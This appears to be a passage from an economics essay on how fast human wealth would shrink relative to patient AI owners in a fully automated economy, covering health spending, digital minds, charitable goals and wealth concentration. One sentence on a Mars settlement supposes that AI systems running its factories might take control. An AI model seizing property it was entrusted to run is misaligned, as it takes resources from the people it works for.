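### The drain into the machine economy

Patel describes an economy in two parts. In the human part, people perform, teach and make coffee for each other. In the machine part, machines build factories, do research and make goods. Some of the money in the human part keeps flowing out, because people buy goods from the machine part, which has no need for human baristas. He infers that the human part's share of the whole economy will keep shrinking.

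If investment no longer needs human workers, people could spend nine tenths of their budgets on each other while labour's share of all income fell to almost nothing. This is likely if the machine economy grows faster than spending on human services, but it doesn't mean humans get poorer. If humans own the machines, the profits from whatever people buy return to human owners, and the only loss is the resources used up.

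Patel's scenario implies that humans would lose wealth if AI systems owned the machines. An AI owner would keep what it earns, and Imas sees no reason to expect that a fully autonomous AI would prefer to deal with humans. The money would then return to humans only if AI owners hired them. Trammell thinks they might, since even workers who are worse at everything can be worth hiring for the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest. But that hiring would run into the difficulties Patel described.

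How much of their capital humans use up depends on how much they own to begin with. At a return of 30%, people who own the 16.7 units of capital calculated earlier can buy 5 units of machine goods a year forever. If they own only 10 units, they earn 3 in the first year, so they have to sell capital to keep buying 5, and they run out after about three years. After that, they could still play music for each other, but they couldn't pay for machine goods with it.

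How fast wealth moves from humans to AIs also depends on what AI-owned firms charge. In the earlier case, humans own 99 units and an AI owns 1. If humans spend 5% of their wealth a year on goods from AI-owned firms, and the price just covers the resources in the goods, the AI's share of wealth after 20 years is 2.7%, as it was with the yachts. If half the price is profit, its share is 47%. Human-owned factories would normally undercut such prices, so the AI would need something like a monopoly to gain that much.

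Some humans may also behave like the AI owners. Patel doubts that Elon Musk particularly cares whether his future researchers are humans or AIs. A violinist who owns no capital depends on other people paying to hear her. If wealth passes to people who would rather build rockets, she loses her income, even though humans still hold the wealth.

### Reading national consumption figures as the loss

In an economy full of human services, the national accounts could be a badly misleading guide to how much humans consume. If humans own 100 units of capital that earn 30 a year, pay each other 70 for services and buy 5 units of machine goods, the accounts would report an income of 100, consumption of 75 and saving of 25.

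Humans' capital earns 30 units in the first year and grows by 25, so m is 5%. If m stays at 5%, humans will have 37% of their potential wealth after 20 years. Assuming that people consume three quarters of these earnings, as they do of their income, would wrongly put m at 22.5% and leave them with 1% of their potential wealth after the same period.

How much of their wealth people use up depends on how large their spending on machine goods is compared with their wealth, not on its share of their total spending. If 90% of spending goes to other people, the remaining 10% can still be large compared with wealth. The concert-goers above spend a shrinking share of their budget on machine goods but use up no less of their wealth.

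Labour's share of income is no better a guide, because humans could earn most of the income in the statistics while owning very little of what exists. Patel asked whether labour's share could still be high in a world where probes copied themselves from star to star. Trammell thought it could, "the way we usually count it". GDP covers only final consumption and investment. Imas added that once AI systems count as beings in their own right, the answer depends entirely on the accounting.

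## Wants that could stay expensive: longer life and digital experience

Most of the money people pay for beaches or concerts goes to other people. Medical care in an automated economy would be different, because machines would develop the drugs, grow the organs and perform the surgery. Buying another year of life would use up machine time and materials that could have gone into new factories, as would renting a data centre to run a simulated world for pleasure. Neither want depends on status or other people's company.

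### Why another year of life keeps its value

Health accounted for 5.2% of Americans' total spending in 1950 and 15.4% in 2000. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) argues that this was a sensible response to getting richer. A third car does little for someone who already has two, but an extra year of life gives them another year to enjoy everything they own.

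In the simplest version of their model, a person divides her yearly income between consumption c and health spending h, which raises her life expectancy. Her lifetime satisfaction is her life expectancy multiplied by her satisfaction in a year, which is

u(c) = b + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ).

The constant b sets the value of being alive relative to being dead, which counts as zero. Economists usually leave b out because it doesn't affect a choice between cars and holidays, but it matters a great deal in a choice between cars and extra years of life. If γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so a year's satisfaction can approach b but never exceed it. A very rich person therefore gains little from consuming more in the years she already has, but still gains nearly b from each extra year.

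Dividing a year's satisfaction by the satisfaction from one more unit of consumption gives the price she would put on a year of life:

value of a year = b × c^γ − c / (γ − 1).

At γ = 2, doubling her consumption makes a year of life more than four times as valuable to her. She divides her money best when

h / c = η × (value of a year / c),

where η (eta) is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1%. The table assumes that η is always 0.05, and that a year of life is worth four years' consumption at today's level. (At γ = 1, a logarithm replaces the second term of the satisfaction formula.)

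| Consumption, compared with today | Value of a year at γ = 1, in years of consumption | Health share of spending at γ = 1 | Value of a year at γ = 2, in years of consumption | Health share of spending at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 4 | 17% | 4 | 17% |
| 10 times | 6.3 | 24% | 49 | 71% |
| 100 times | 8.6 | 30% | 499 | 96% |

In the bottom row at γ = 2, she spends about 12,000 times as much on health as she does today and lives 60% longer. The gain is small relative to the spending, but nothing else she could buy would benefit her as much.

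The health share rises only if γ is high enough. Below 1, a year of life never becomes more valuable relative to consumption. Above 1 it does, but medicine may also become less effective as people spend more on it, which lowers η. Hall and Jones explain that the result depends on whether the value of consumption falls faster than the returns to medicine. In their full model, which treats each age group separately, the value of consumption falls faster at their central value of γ = 2, so the best health share rises. At γ = 1.01, the returns to medicine fall faster, and the best share slowly declines.

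### The American record since 2000

Hall and Jones take γ = 2 from research on saving, asset prices and labour supply. They set the value of a life at $3 million for people in their late thirties, near the bottom of a published range of about $2 million to $9 million. They also assume that medical progress and higher spending explain two thirds of the fall in death rates since 1950. In most of their runs, the optimal health share is above 30% by 2050, and the full range is 23% to 45%.

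Actual spending has risen more slowly than that. Health care rose from 13.3% of American GDP in 2000 to 17.2% in 2010, according to Conversable Economist's *US Health Care Expenditures* (2025), then barely changed for a decade apart from a jump during the pandemic. It reached 18.0% in 2024, according to the *NHE Fact Sheet* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. Hall and Jones exclude investment from total spending, which would raise the 2024 share to about 21%.

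CRFB's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise* reports a CMS projection that US health spending will reach 20.6% of GDP in 2034, or about 24% on Hall and Jones's measure. To reach 30% by 2050, the share would then have to rise by 0.4 percentage points a year, but it has risen by just over 0.2 points a year since 2000. Spending seems to be heading for the lower part of Hall and Jones's range.

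This is a loose test of the theory, because Hall and Jones calculate what a nation should spend to make its people best off. Patients paid only 11% of the 2024 total out of pocket, so governments and insurers made many of the choices. Much of the projected growth also comes from baby boomers reaching Medicare age. A bigger problem for the theory is that richer Americans don't spend proportionally more on health than poorer ones. Hall and Jones reply that insurance hides what individuals would choose, and that across countries health spending rises faster than income.

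Even a health share of 96% would be little evidence about m. Hall and Jones's economy has no capital, so people in it can't save and choose only how to divide their spending. A family that consumes 5 units a year uses up the same amount of wealth whether it spends 4 of them on medicine or all 5 on cars. As Conversable Economist also notes, every dollar of health spending is somebody's income, and today much of it is a transfer to doctors and nurses.

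### Cheap cures and endless care

A medical advance may cost a lot to discover but almost nothing to supply. Suppose humans own 100 units of wealth and spend 2 of them on research that ends ageing, after which each dose costs pennies. This is a one-time loss of 2% of their potential wealth, however long they live afterwards.

Humans could lose far more if an AI owner held the only recipe for a cure. At γ = 2, people who consume a hundred times as much as today would value a year of life at about 500 years' consumption, so the owner could charge almost anything. Paying the owner 5% of their wealth a year would cost them as much as renting beaches from it, which raised the AI's share of wealth from 1% to 64% in 20 years. But humans' own AI systems could probably find a rival cure, which would hold the price down.

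Other medical care costs more for each year of life it adds. Hall and Jones estimate that in 2000 it cost about $39,000 to save a year of life for people in their early fifties, $125,000 for those in their early eighties and $379,000 for those in their early nineties. If better treatments were always available at higher prices, people who wanted to stay alive could always spend more on them.

The effect on saving depends on how quickly the benefit of extra care shrinks as spending rises. Suppose each doubling of a person's yearly spending on care cuts her risk of dying that year by 16%. This is an elasticity of 0.25, the low end of Hall and Jones's estimates for the very young and the middle-aged. Each doubling then divides the benefit of another unit of care by 2.4, compared with 4 for ordinary goods at γ = 2. Once she spends mostly on care, she saves as if her γ were 1.25. At a return of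 30% and a ρ of 1%, she consumes 6.8% of her wealth a year.

Wanting endless care can raise or lower m, depending on what people would have done without that want. Someone with γ = 2 who never tires of ordinary goods would otherwise consume 15.5% a year and keep less than a thousandth of her potential wealth by the time a patient AI's wealth had grown a millionfold. Future care gives her a reason to save, and she could keep up to 4%. But a man who wants a fixed 5 units a year out of 100 would otherwise have kept 83%, and if he also wants endless care, he keeps only about 4%.

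Both results assume that extra spending will always reduce risk at the same rate, which is doubtful. Hall and Jones find that the elasticity drops to 0.042 for the oldest people, and they note that if nobody could live past 100, health spending would stop rising at that point. Curing old age wouldn't completely remove the desire for longer life, because people would still die in accidents. Someone who values each year of life at 500 years' consumption and has 40 years left would value her life at 20,000 years' consumption. She would pay up to twice her ordinary yearly budget to remove a one-in-ten-thousand yearly risk of death. But she can only spend that much if somebody sells the extra safety, and some ways of avoiding risk, such as staying at home, are free.

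Billionaires' spending today can't show how much of their wealth people would spend to live longer, because there is so little medical care for them to buy. US health spending averaged $15,474 per person in 2024, according to CMS. A woman with $8 billion who spent a thousand times that on herself would spend only 0.2% of her wealth a year.

### Longer lives and saving

A longer life also gives people a reason to consume less each year, since they have to make their money last. The table shows the fraction of her wealth that the standard saver consumes in the first year if ρ is 1% and she plans to leave nothing behind.

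| γ | Return | 20 years left | 60 years left | 500 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 5.5% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 5% | 6.6% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 30% | 16.2% | 15.5% | 15.5% |

At γ = 1, going from 20 to 500 years cuts her consumption by four fifths. At γ = 2 and a return of 30%, it makes almost no difference. At that return, one unit of consumption sixty years from now costs her less than a ten-millionth of a unit today, so she can pay for centuries of extra life with a tiny share of her wealth. She consumes a lot because her wealth is growing so fast, and a longer life doesn't slow that growth.

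Not knowing when she will die has a similar effect. If she doesn't care about her heirs, a 2% yearly risk of death is like adding two percentage points to her yearly rate of impatience. This matters a great deal at γ = 1 but very little at γ = 2 when returns are high.

The larger difference comes at the end of life. A selfish saver with 20 years left consumes her whole fortune by the time she dies, whatever her γ. If she instead has 500 years left and γ = 1, she still has 82% of her potential wealth after those 20 years. Living longer changes much less if parents leave their fortunes to equally careful heirs. So saving would rise most among patient owners who have no heirs or expect their heirs to squander the money.

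### Simulated worlds for biological people

Even someone who lives for centuries has only about 16 waking hours a day. That limits her use of anything that needs her attention, including a simulated world. The computer only has to produce what she can see, hear and feel at that moment, in no more detail than her senses can pick up.

The H100, the NVIDIA chip that Patel mentioned, rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If a convincing digital world needed ten of them, which is only a guess, a person who spent every waking hour there would use $160,000 of computing a year. That is a lot for most people today, but it would be 0.002% of an $8 billion fortune.

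She might also want the place to have inhabitants who think like people. If each needed an H100, a town of a thousand would cost $16 million a year for the same hours. But she can talk to only a few of them at once, and the computer could leave the rest off until she met them. Her own hours therefore still limit how much computing she uses, unless she cares whether the inhabitants go on living while she is elsewhere.

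Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe other limits on human enjoyment. Hunger regulates the pleasure of eating, and boredom and tolerance weaken most repeated pleasures. Technology may loosen these limits for biological people too, although Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes could destroy parts of human nature that we value, or even a person's identity.

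### What it would cost to run a mind

A person who existed as software would have no fixed number of waking hours. Nobody knows how to turn a person into software, or whether the result would be conscious or would still be the same person. But we can roughly estimate how much the computing would cost.

Computer scientists measure processing speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine performs each second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways to estimate this, such as modelling the brain's mechanisms or scaling up from a part that computers can already imitate. He finds estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more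 than 10^21.

An H100 can perform almost 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, according to NVIDIA. Renting one all year at $2.74 an hour costs about $24,000, so the yearly bill would be:

| FLOP/s needed | One mind at normal speed | One mind at 1,000 times normal speed, or 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | $240 | $240,000 |
| 10^15 | $24,000 | $24 million |
| 10^17 | $2.4 million | $2.4 billion |
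| 10^21 | $24 billion | $24 trillion |

The two options in the last column cost the same only if the cost of a faster mind rises in proportion to its speed. Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost to rise nearly in proportion at first, then more steeply as machines approach their physical limits. Copies avoid this problem because each can run on its own chip.

The cost of renting chips adds little to the uncertainty. Using the median advertised rent of $3.53 an hour would raise every figure by 29%, while Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the rent at $2.82, down from $6.62 in late 2023, although it has hardly moved since the summer of 2025. This fall contradicts Patel's remark that an H100 costs more to rent than it did three years ago.

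The table probably understates the cost of running a particular person. Carlsmith estimates the computing power needed to perform tasks as well as a brain does, and reproducing someone's memories and character might take more. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory, that data reach its processors in time, and that the right software exists. But better chips and software could make the same mind much cheaper to run.

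On the middle estimate, living as software at normal speed would be an ordinary household expense. A person with $1 million would spend 2.4% of her wealth on it each year, and that share would soon become negligible if her wealth grew. She might cost less to support than a biological person, who needs food and a house. If she worked and earned enough to cover the expense, it wouldn't reduce her wealth.

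### Faster minds

Running faster is a different kind of want. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least thousands of times as fast as human ones, because computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. On the middle estimate, $24 million would buy a thousand years of experience within one calendar year. If the owner values the thousandth year as much as the first, she will keep wanting more speed until she reaches the limits of the hardware.

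This may make her save nearly everything for a long time. If she puts off speeding up and invests the $24 million for ten years at a return of 30%, she can buy 20,000 years of experience instead of 1,000, assuming the rent stays the same. Her satisfaction rises in proportion to what she spends, so her γ for computing is zero. She therefore keeps waiting until growth slows, like the earlier saver with γ = 0.5.

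She has to stay at normal speed while she waits. If she discounts each year she lives through by 1%, speeding up makes her more impatient per calendar year. At 1,000 times normal speed, a return of 30% per calendar year is only 0.03% per year of experience. With γ = 2 for her ordinary consumption, she would have less than 1% of her wealth left after one calendar year, even before paying for the computing. If rich people became fast minds early, human wealth could disappear within a few years. Shulman and Bostrom show only that such minds could benefit from great wealth, and how far humans fall behind depends on when those minds consume it.

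### Copies

A woman with $8 billion could run a thousand digital copies of herself for 0.3% of her wealth a year, or 100,000 copies for 30%. Even if each copy were easy to satisfy, there would be no limit to how much they could consume in total.

But it is unclear why she would want them for her own sake. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether a copy would be a new person or another instance of the same one. If it is a new person, its pleasures are no more hers than her sister's are, and making more copies belongs with the goal of creating new minds. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom define a "super-beneficiary" as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being, but first argue that digital minds would qualify because there could be so many of them.

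Copies could consume a great deal even if nobody wanted them for pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom describe how firms might keep producing digital workers until wages barely covered the cost of running them. If governments then supported every mind that couldn't support itself, the demand for payments would be practically insatiable. That demand would result from policy, and the total cost would depend on who was allowed to make copies.

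### Minds that enjoy more

Most of Shulman and Bostrom's other arguments concern how much well-being a mind gets from a given amount of resources. They suggest, for instance, that evolution made human pain more intense than human pleasure because an animal can lose its whole future in a few moments in a fire but can't gain as much from any single meal. Engineers wouldn't have to copy this imbalance, so a digital mind's pleasures could be as intense as the worst human pain.

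More intense pleasure alone would not change how much such a mind saves. If every unit of consumption brings it a thousand times as much pleasure, both now and later, its best plan is the same as before, just as a lasting price cut leaves the standard saver's spending unchanged. Some minds would want very little. Shulman and Bostrom imagine one whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist, and it would be fully satisfied without consuming anything.

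A digital mind that never grew bored would get satisfaction from additional consumption that fell off more slowly, so it would have a lower γ, save more during rapid growth and consume more afterwards. Shulman and Bostrom also think a larger mind might contain a greater amount of experience, which would give an owner a reason to keep adding hardware to herself. That is the most speculative of their suggestions, since nobody knows whether experience comes in amounts that grow with the size of a mind.

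### How much weight to give these wants

Simulated worlds and cheap cures probably won't prevent satiation, because people have limited time and senses for simulations, and one treatment is enough for a cure. Endless medical care is the most plausible exception for people alive today. They already want to live longer, and at γ = 2 they would want this more and more relative to other things. Whether they will be able to keep buying extra years at ever higher prices is closer to a guess. The American health share is only weak evidence, because it reflects many small purchases of ordinary care by people far poorer than the owners of an automated economy would be.

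Fast minds could consume far more wealth, but the technology may never exist, and many people might refuse to use it. Fast minds also matter less the later they arrive, because people who wait to consume until growth has ended lose almost no ground to others, as with Shulman's Eudaimonians.

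## Goals that can absorb any amount of wealth

A person can enjoy only so much in a day, but her goals for the rest of the world may have no such limit. Goals without this limit are expansive ends. An astronomer with a telescope the size of a valley could still use one the size of the Moon, and a donor who has helped a million people could help a million more. Other examples are settling space, founding a large family, building monuments and creating happy lives.

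People with such goals won't necessarily use up everything they own. Their goals give them a reason to keep saving after they have satisfied their own wants, and some of what they buy is productive capital. For example, someone may fulfill a lifelong dream by founding a settlement on Mars where robots build more robots.

### When a grand project is also an investment

Three questions help to separate consumption from investment:

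1. Does the spending leave an asset?
2. Does the asset earn a competitive return?
3. Does it stay under the control of people with the same aims?

If the answer is yes each time, the project costs humans no ground against a patient AI, however extravagant it looks.

| Project | Leaves an asset? | Competitive return? | Same aims? | What counts as consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | Knowledge | Only if it improves production | While the results stay private | Research with no productive use |
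| Mars settlement | Factories and homes | Factories yes, homes no | Doubtful | Homes, parks and passenger flights |
| Cathedral | A building | No | Usually | Nearly all of the cost |
| Grant to the poor | Whatever recipients keep | Depends on what they buy | No | Whatever recipients consume |

Useful research often benefits rivals too. If humans own 99 units and an AI owns 1, humans might spend 1 unit on a discovery that makes everyone's remaining wealth worth 5% more. Humans end up with 102.9 units and the AI with 1.05, so the AI's share rises only from 1% to 1.01%. If humans had kept the discovery secret, the AI's share would have fallen to 0.96%.

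If the Mars founder spends 8 units on factories that earn the market return and 2 on homes, parks and flights, only the 2 are consumption. Trammell and Patel suggest that large amounts of capital could one day operate productively in outer space, beyond any country's jurisdiction. That would help the founder avoid taxes but make her ownership harder to enforce. The settlers might declare independence, or the AI systems running the factories might take control. If the settlers took over, humanity would be as rich as before, though the founder might not get the future she paid for.

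A grant that the poor spend on food counts as consumption, though the donor may rightly think food is the best use of the money. The test measures only how far humans fall behind AI owners in wealth, not whether they spent well.

Biological reproduction is too slow to use up wealth that grows at 30% a year, which doubles in less than three years. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano suggests that people who care more about the future may have more children to influence it. In an automated economy these children would earn little or no wage income, and Trammell and Patel note that each would inherit less. But dividing a fortune doesn't reduce its total, and the earlier example of heirs showed that at a 30% return, a growing family needs only slightly more wealth than a stable one to provide for all its descendants. People who wanted to create digital minds, however, could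 do so as fast as they could pay for the computers.

### Counting only the shortfall

Many cherished projects earn something, but less than their owners could get elsewhere. If a project earns 20% a year when the market earns 30%, only the shortfall of 10 percentage points counts as consumption. An owner who puts 5 units into it gives up 0.5 units in the first year, whereas she would lose all 5 if she burned them as fuel.

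The shortfall can simply be added to m:

rate of falling behind = m + (share of wealth in the project × shortfall).

A woman who consumes nothing and always keeps half of her wealth in this project falls behind by 5% a year. After 20 years she has 37% of the wealth she could have had, the same share as someone who consumed 5% of their wealth every year.

The low yearly cost understates her loss if she never sells. After five years her 5 units are worth 61% of what they would have been worth in the market, and after twenty years only 14%. If she holds the project forever, the shortfalls have a present value of 5 units, so she eventually loses as much as if she had burned the money at the start. Her loss is limited if she puts in 5 units once and leaves her other 95 in the market, but unlimited if she keeps adding to the project as she gets richer.

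For the Mars settlement, the founder can count the 2 units spent on homes and flights as consumption at once, or count the 0.6 units a year that this money would have earned. Including both would count the same spending twice.

### Scruples about how to get rich

The same measure applies to wealth that people forgo because of scruples about how they acquire resources, which consumption figures leave out. Christiano's essay on strategy-stealing groups these scruples with other reasons people fall behind. A philanthropist may refuse to own companies that she considers cruel or dangerous. If this lowers her return from 30% to 28%, she falls behind as fast as someone who consumes 2% of his wealth a year, and after 20 years she has 67% of what she could have had. Her scruple lowers her return by the same two points every year, however rich she gets, whereas a fixed amount of luxury spending takes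 up a smaller share of a person's wealth as it grows.

A restriction makes a human investor fall behind her rivals only if they don't face it too. A law that keeps everyone out of a profitable but dangerous business lowers the AI's return as well as hers.

Christiano described a related problem in *Why might the future be good?* Organisations that value expansion for its own sake can expand aggressively, while those with other aims find it hard to expand without compromising them. He thought this might change once people could build systems that treat expansion purely as a means. An aligned AI could also look for investments that its owner accepts and that pay almost as well, but it could do little for her if she objected to the most profitable ones. Nobody has measured this shortfall in returns, but even one percentage point would matter as much as the lower end of the range for billionaires'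 consumption.

### Values that modest resources can satisfy

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes bounded values, which have a maximum, from linear values, which keep increasing in proportion to resources. Humans could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies. Someone who wants a free and happy civilisation in our solar system could get nearly everything she wants from a tiny fraction of those resources. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one twenty-billionth of what was possible.

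People whose values have an upper limit may still act as if those values were linear. Forethought gives the example of someone who thinks the value of the whole universe is capped. If the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, humans can change the total only slightly, and value rises almost linearly over such a small range. Similarly, a charity may eventually run out of good uses for money, but the last dollar of a $1,000 donation will do about as much good as the first.

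Linear goals needn't be altruistic. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Forethought imagines people who want galaxies as collector's items, more and more shrines to themselves, or larger works of art than a cosmic rival's. Someone who wants to collect galaxies has as much reason to save as a philanthropist does.

Even a weak goal of this kind can come to dominate what a person spends. Consider a woman with γ = 2 for her own consumption who spends 10 units a year and puts 1 of them towards a cause. Let α now measure how fast further spending on the cause loses its appeal. As her yearly spending rises, the share that goes to the cause is:

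| Total spending | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 75% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 99.99% | 97% | 10% |

At α = 0, she never spends more than 9 units on herself, because beyond that point she always values another unit more if it goes to the cause. At α = 2, the value of another unit falls equally fast for both kinds of spending, so the share she spends on herself stays the same as she gets richer.

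### Patient investors until they spend

A person with a linear goal usually does best by spending late. At a return of 30%, a unit invested for ten years pays for 20 times as many happy lives, or shrines, as a unit spent now. In his 2013 essay, Christiano argues that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people should first secure a reasonable share of the resources and spend it later. Shulman makes the same argument with his Eudaimonians.

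It is hard to decide when "later" has come, and philanthropists already disagree about it. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast about early-stage research, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson discuss the case for investing now. They think a donor who takes advanced AI seriously could plausibly expect returns of 10 to 100 times her money. She could then give most of it during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. At that point she could pay for AI to do the work that charities now struggle to find people for.

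According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a draft by MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of her current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund recommends 30–50%, arguing that philanthropic funding will grow faster than AI investments because many future donors already hold those investments. Even if the donor's goal is linear, other donors' funding can reduce how much good her later dollars do. If her money grows tenfold but the total money available for her cause grows twentyfold, a later dollar might do only a twentieth as much good, so her ten later dollars would achieve half of what one dollar achieves today.

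A patient AI would keep reinvesting throughout the explosion, which neither plan does. Donors who spend everything at the start retain nothing, by the measure used here. The three questions don't cover spending that protects wealth, such as the biodefence and information security that Davidson and MacAskill mention, which may leave no asset that anyone can sell. If humans own 99 units and face a 2% chance of losing them all, paying 1 unit to remove the danger saves them almost 2 units on average.

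People who want to wait also have to make sure that whoever inherits their money still wants the same thing. Christiano calls children "very lossy copies" of their parents' values. Foundations have a similar problem, because their aims drift over time towards those of the people they can hire. Forethought mentions a possible remedy, in which a donor irrevocably gives her money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. Trammell and Patel expect more wealth to end up in trusts that stop heirs from spending it quickly, since in an automated economy a family could almost never recover from one generation's splurge.

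American foundations generally have to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel call this minimum close to meaningless if returns are many times higher. They are right that it would do little to limit a foundation's size, since at a return of 30% its assets would still grow by 25% a year. But it would do a lot to limit the foundation's share of total wealth if the recipients consumed the payouts, because the foundation would then fall behind a patient AI by 5% a year, however high returns were.

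### Counting only preferences about the long run

Christiano proposes counting only people's preferences about the long run in the comparison. Suppose that people who care only about their own lifetimes own nine tenths of human wealth. That leaves 9.9 units of human wealth for long-run goals against the AI's 1, so the AI has 9.2% of the total, as in his original example. The fraction f in that example can therefore stand for either the share of human wealth owned by people with long-run goals or the share of their resources that each person sets aside.

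The proposal works best if everyone else consumes what they own. It is too pessimistic if they reinvest some of their wealth and their heirs have larger ambitions, and too optimistic if they give their wealth to an AI.

In 2013, Christiano thought that altruists would create most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of its resources, because self-interested people have little reason to create large populations or to make sure that new minds are happy. On Forethought's linear view, a mostly great future would need most of the accessible resources. Both claims could be true, because altruists with 1% might create nearly all the value that ever exists and still achieve only a small part of what was possible.

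### How many people have such goals

One objection is that few people have goals that can absorb any amount of wealth, or care about them much. Forethought puts the total wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion. At a 5% return they would earn $800 billion a year, but they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. Within rich countries, wealthier people don't seem to give a larger share to charity and may give a smaller one. If the appeal of giving more fell slowly as people gave, as in the α = 0 and α = 1 columns above, the share should rise steeply with wealth. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that vast wealth wouldn't make people much more generous.

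Income may be the wrong thing to compare with gifts, however, because the table covers how people divide what they spend, and billionaires reinvest most of what they earn. Some of them may intend to give it away later. By the earlier estimates, gifts probably make up at least a quarter of the total that the 400 richest Americans give away and consume. The four Californian technology founders gave away slightly more than all the cash they could have drawn from their companies. These figures suggest that causes matter more to the very rich than the 6% implies, although some of the gifts may have bought admiration or lower taxes.

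A large inheritance doesn't necessarily mean that the person who left it had any goal for the distant future. Trammell and Patel cite Kopczuk and Lupton (2007) for the estimate that around half of the money people leave to their heirs is left over only because they died sooner than they had planned for.

Such goals could become more common as people get richer and run out of other things to buy. Forethought also expects that people who reflect with the help of advanced AI may be more likely to adopt linear values. It roughly guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with approximately linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, about one in a hundred people with linear preferences would be. Most of the new patient investors would then want something other than the general good, but until they started spending, they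 would maintain their share of wealth against an AI as well as altruists would.

A few people with expansive goals may also be enough. Patient owners' share of wealth grows as others consume theirs, and they can also trade for what they want. Forethought compares them to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin bearing Julius Caesar's portrait. He could acquire most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because hardly anyone else wants them as much. Similarly, people content with a pleasant life in the Milky Way might let a small minority have all the other galaxies in return for something they valued more.

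Such bargains would be cheapest early on. Forethought notes that once people are very rich, their remaining wants may be linear too, in which case they would no longer give up distant galaxies for a small price. A patient AI could make the same offers. If the humans who want those galaxies are few and poor, people who don't care who owns them may sell to the AI instead.

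## Adding up across people and comparing with AI owners

To find m for humanity as a whole, we average everyone's m, weighted by how much each person owns. A woman with $8 billion affects the result as much as 80,000 people who own $100,000 each, which is why a few people with expansive goals can matter so much.

### Whose consumption counts

Trammell and Patel give figures for who owns the shares of American public companies. Shares are a better guide here than total wealth because real estate makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own, and an ordinary house wouldn't become more productive if machines did all the work. The table combines their 2023 figures with guesses about m at a return of 30%. The guesses are that the richest 1% consume 3% of their wealth, the middle of the range suggested earlier for billionaires, and that the poorest 90% consume their whole income.

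| American households | Share of public stocks | Assumed m | Contribution to total m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 3% | 1.6% |
| Next 9% | 39% | 10% | 3.9% |
| Other 90% | 7% | 30% | 2.1% |
| All | 100% | | 7.6% |

If the richest 1% consumed 15% of their wealth instead, the total would rise to 14%. If the poorest 90% halved their consumption, the total would fall by only one percentage point. Estimating m from the average household would give 28%, almost four times too high.

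The same weighting may help explain why people seem much more impatient in experiments than in economists' models. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) notes that adults in experiments discount the future by about 33% a year on average, while macroeconomic models use about 5%. Suppose nine tenths of people discount at 36% and the other tenth at 4%, so that the average across people is 33%. If the patient tenth own 93% of all wealth, just as the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of shares, the average weighted by wealth is only 6%. At γ = 1, humanity also consumes 6% of its wealth each year. Experimental estimates vary enormously with context, so this is at most part of the explanation.

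Dividing wealth equally could therefore raise consumption. If every household in the table owned the same amount and kept its old m, Americans would consume 28% of this wealth a year. That figure is probably too high, because people's habits would change. *Why wait?* (2026) reports that poorer people tend to discount the future more steeply, but also that uncertainty or the need to cover basic costs can look like impatience. A family that no longer worries about the rent may start to save. If everyone were a standard saver with the same γ and ρ, dividing wealth differently wouldn't change total consumption, because m wouldn't depend on wealth.

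The effect is clearer when wants are fixed. Suppose one man owns 10,000 units, earns 30% a year and wants to consume 5 units a year. He would eventually retain 99.8% of his potential wealth. If he shared his fortune equally with 99 people who had the same wants, together they would consume 500 units a year and retain 83%. Humanity would give up a sixth of its potential wealth to satisfy a hundred people instead of one, which seems well worth it.

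### Why the most patient owner ends up with nearly everything

Without redistribution, wealth gradually moves to the people who consume the smallest fraction of it. In the end state Ramsey described, patient families are satisfied and impatient ones live at subsistence level. In an economy that needs workers, saving pushes down the return on capital until it equals the rate at which the most patient family discounts the future. That family then stops getting richer, while less patient families consume more than their income until they have only their wages left.

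Full automation changes this outcome if the return on capital stays high no matter how much people save. Impatient owners then keep getting richer too, but their share of total wealth still shrinks, which is why Trammell and Patel expect nearly all of it to go to those who start rich and save most.

Wealth can concentrate slowly. If two people start with equal wealth and γ = 2, but one has a ρ of 1% and the other a ρ of 3%, their m differs by one percentage point. The more patient one then owns 73% of their combined wealth after a century and 99% after five centuries. Differences in γ matter much more at high returns. If both have a ρ of 1% and earn 30%, but one has a γ of 1 and the other a γ of 2, the one with the lower γ owns 95% after 20 years.

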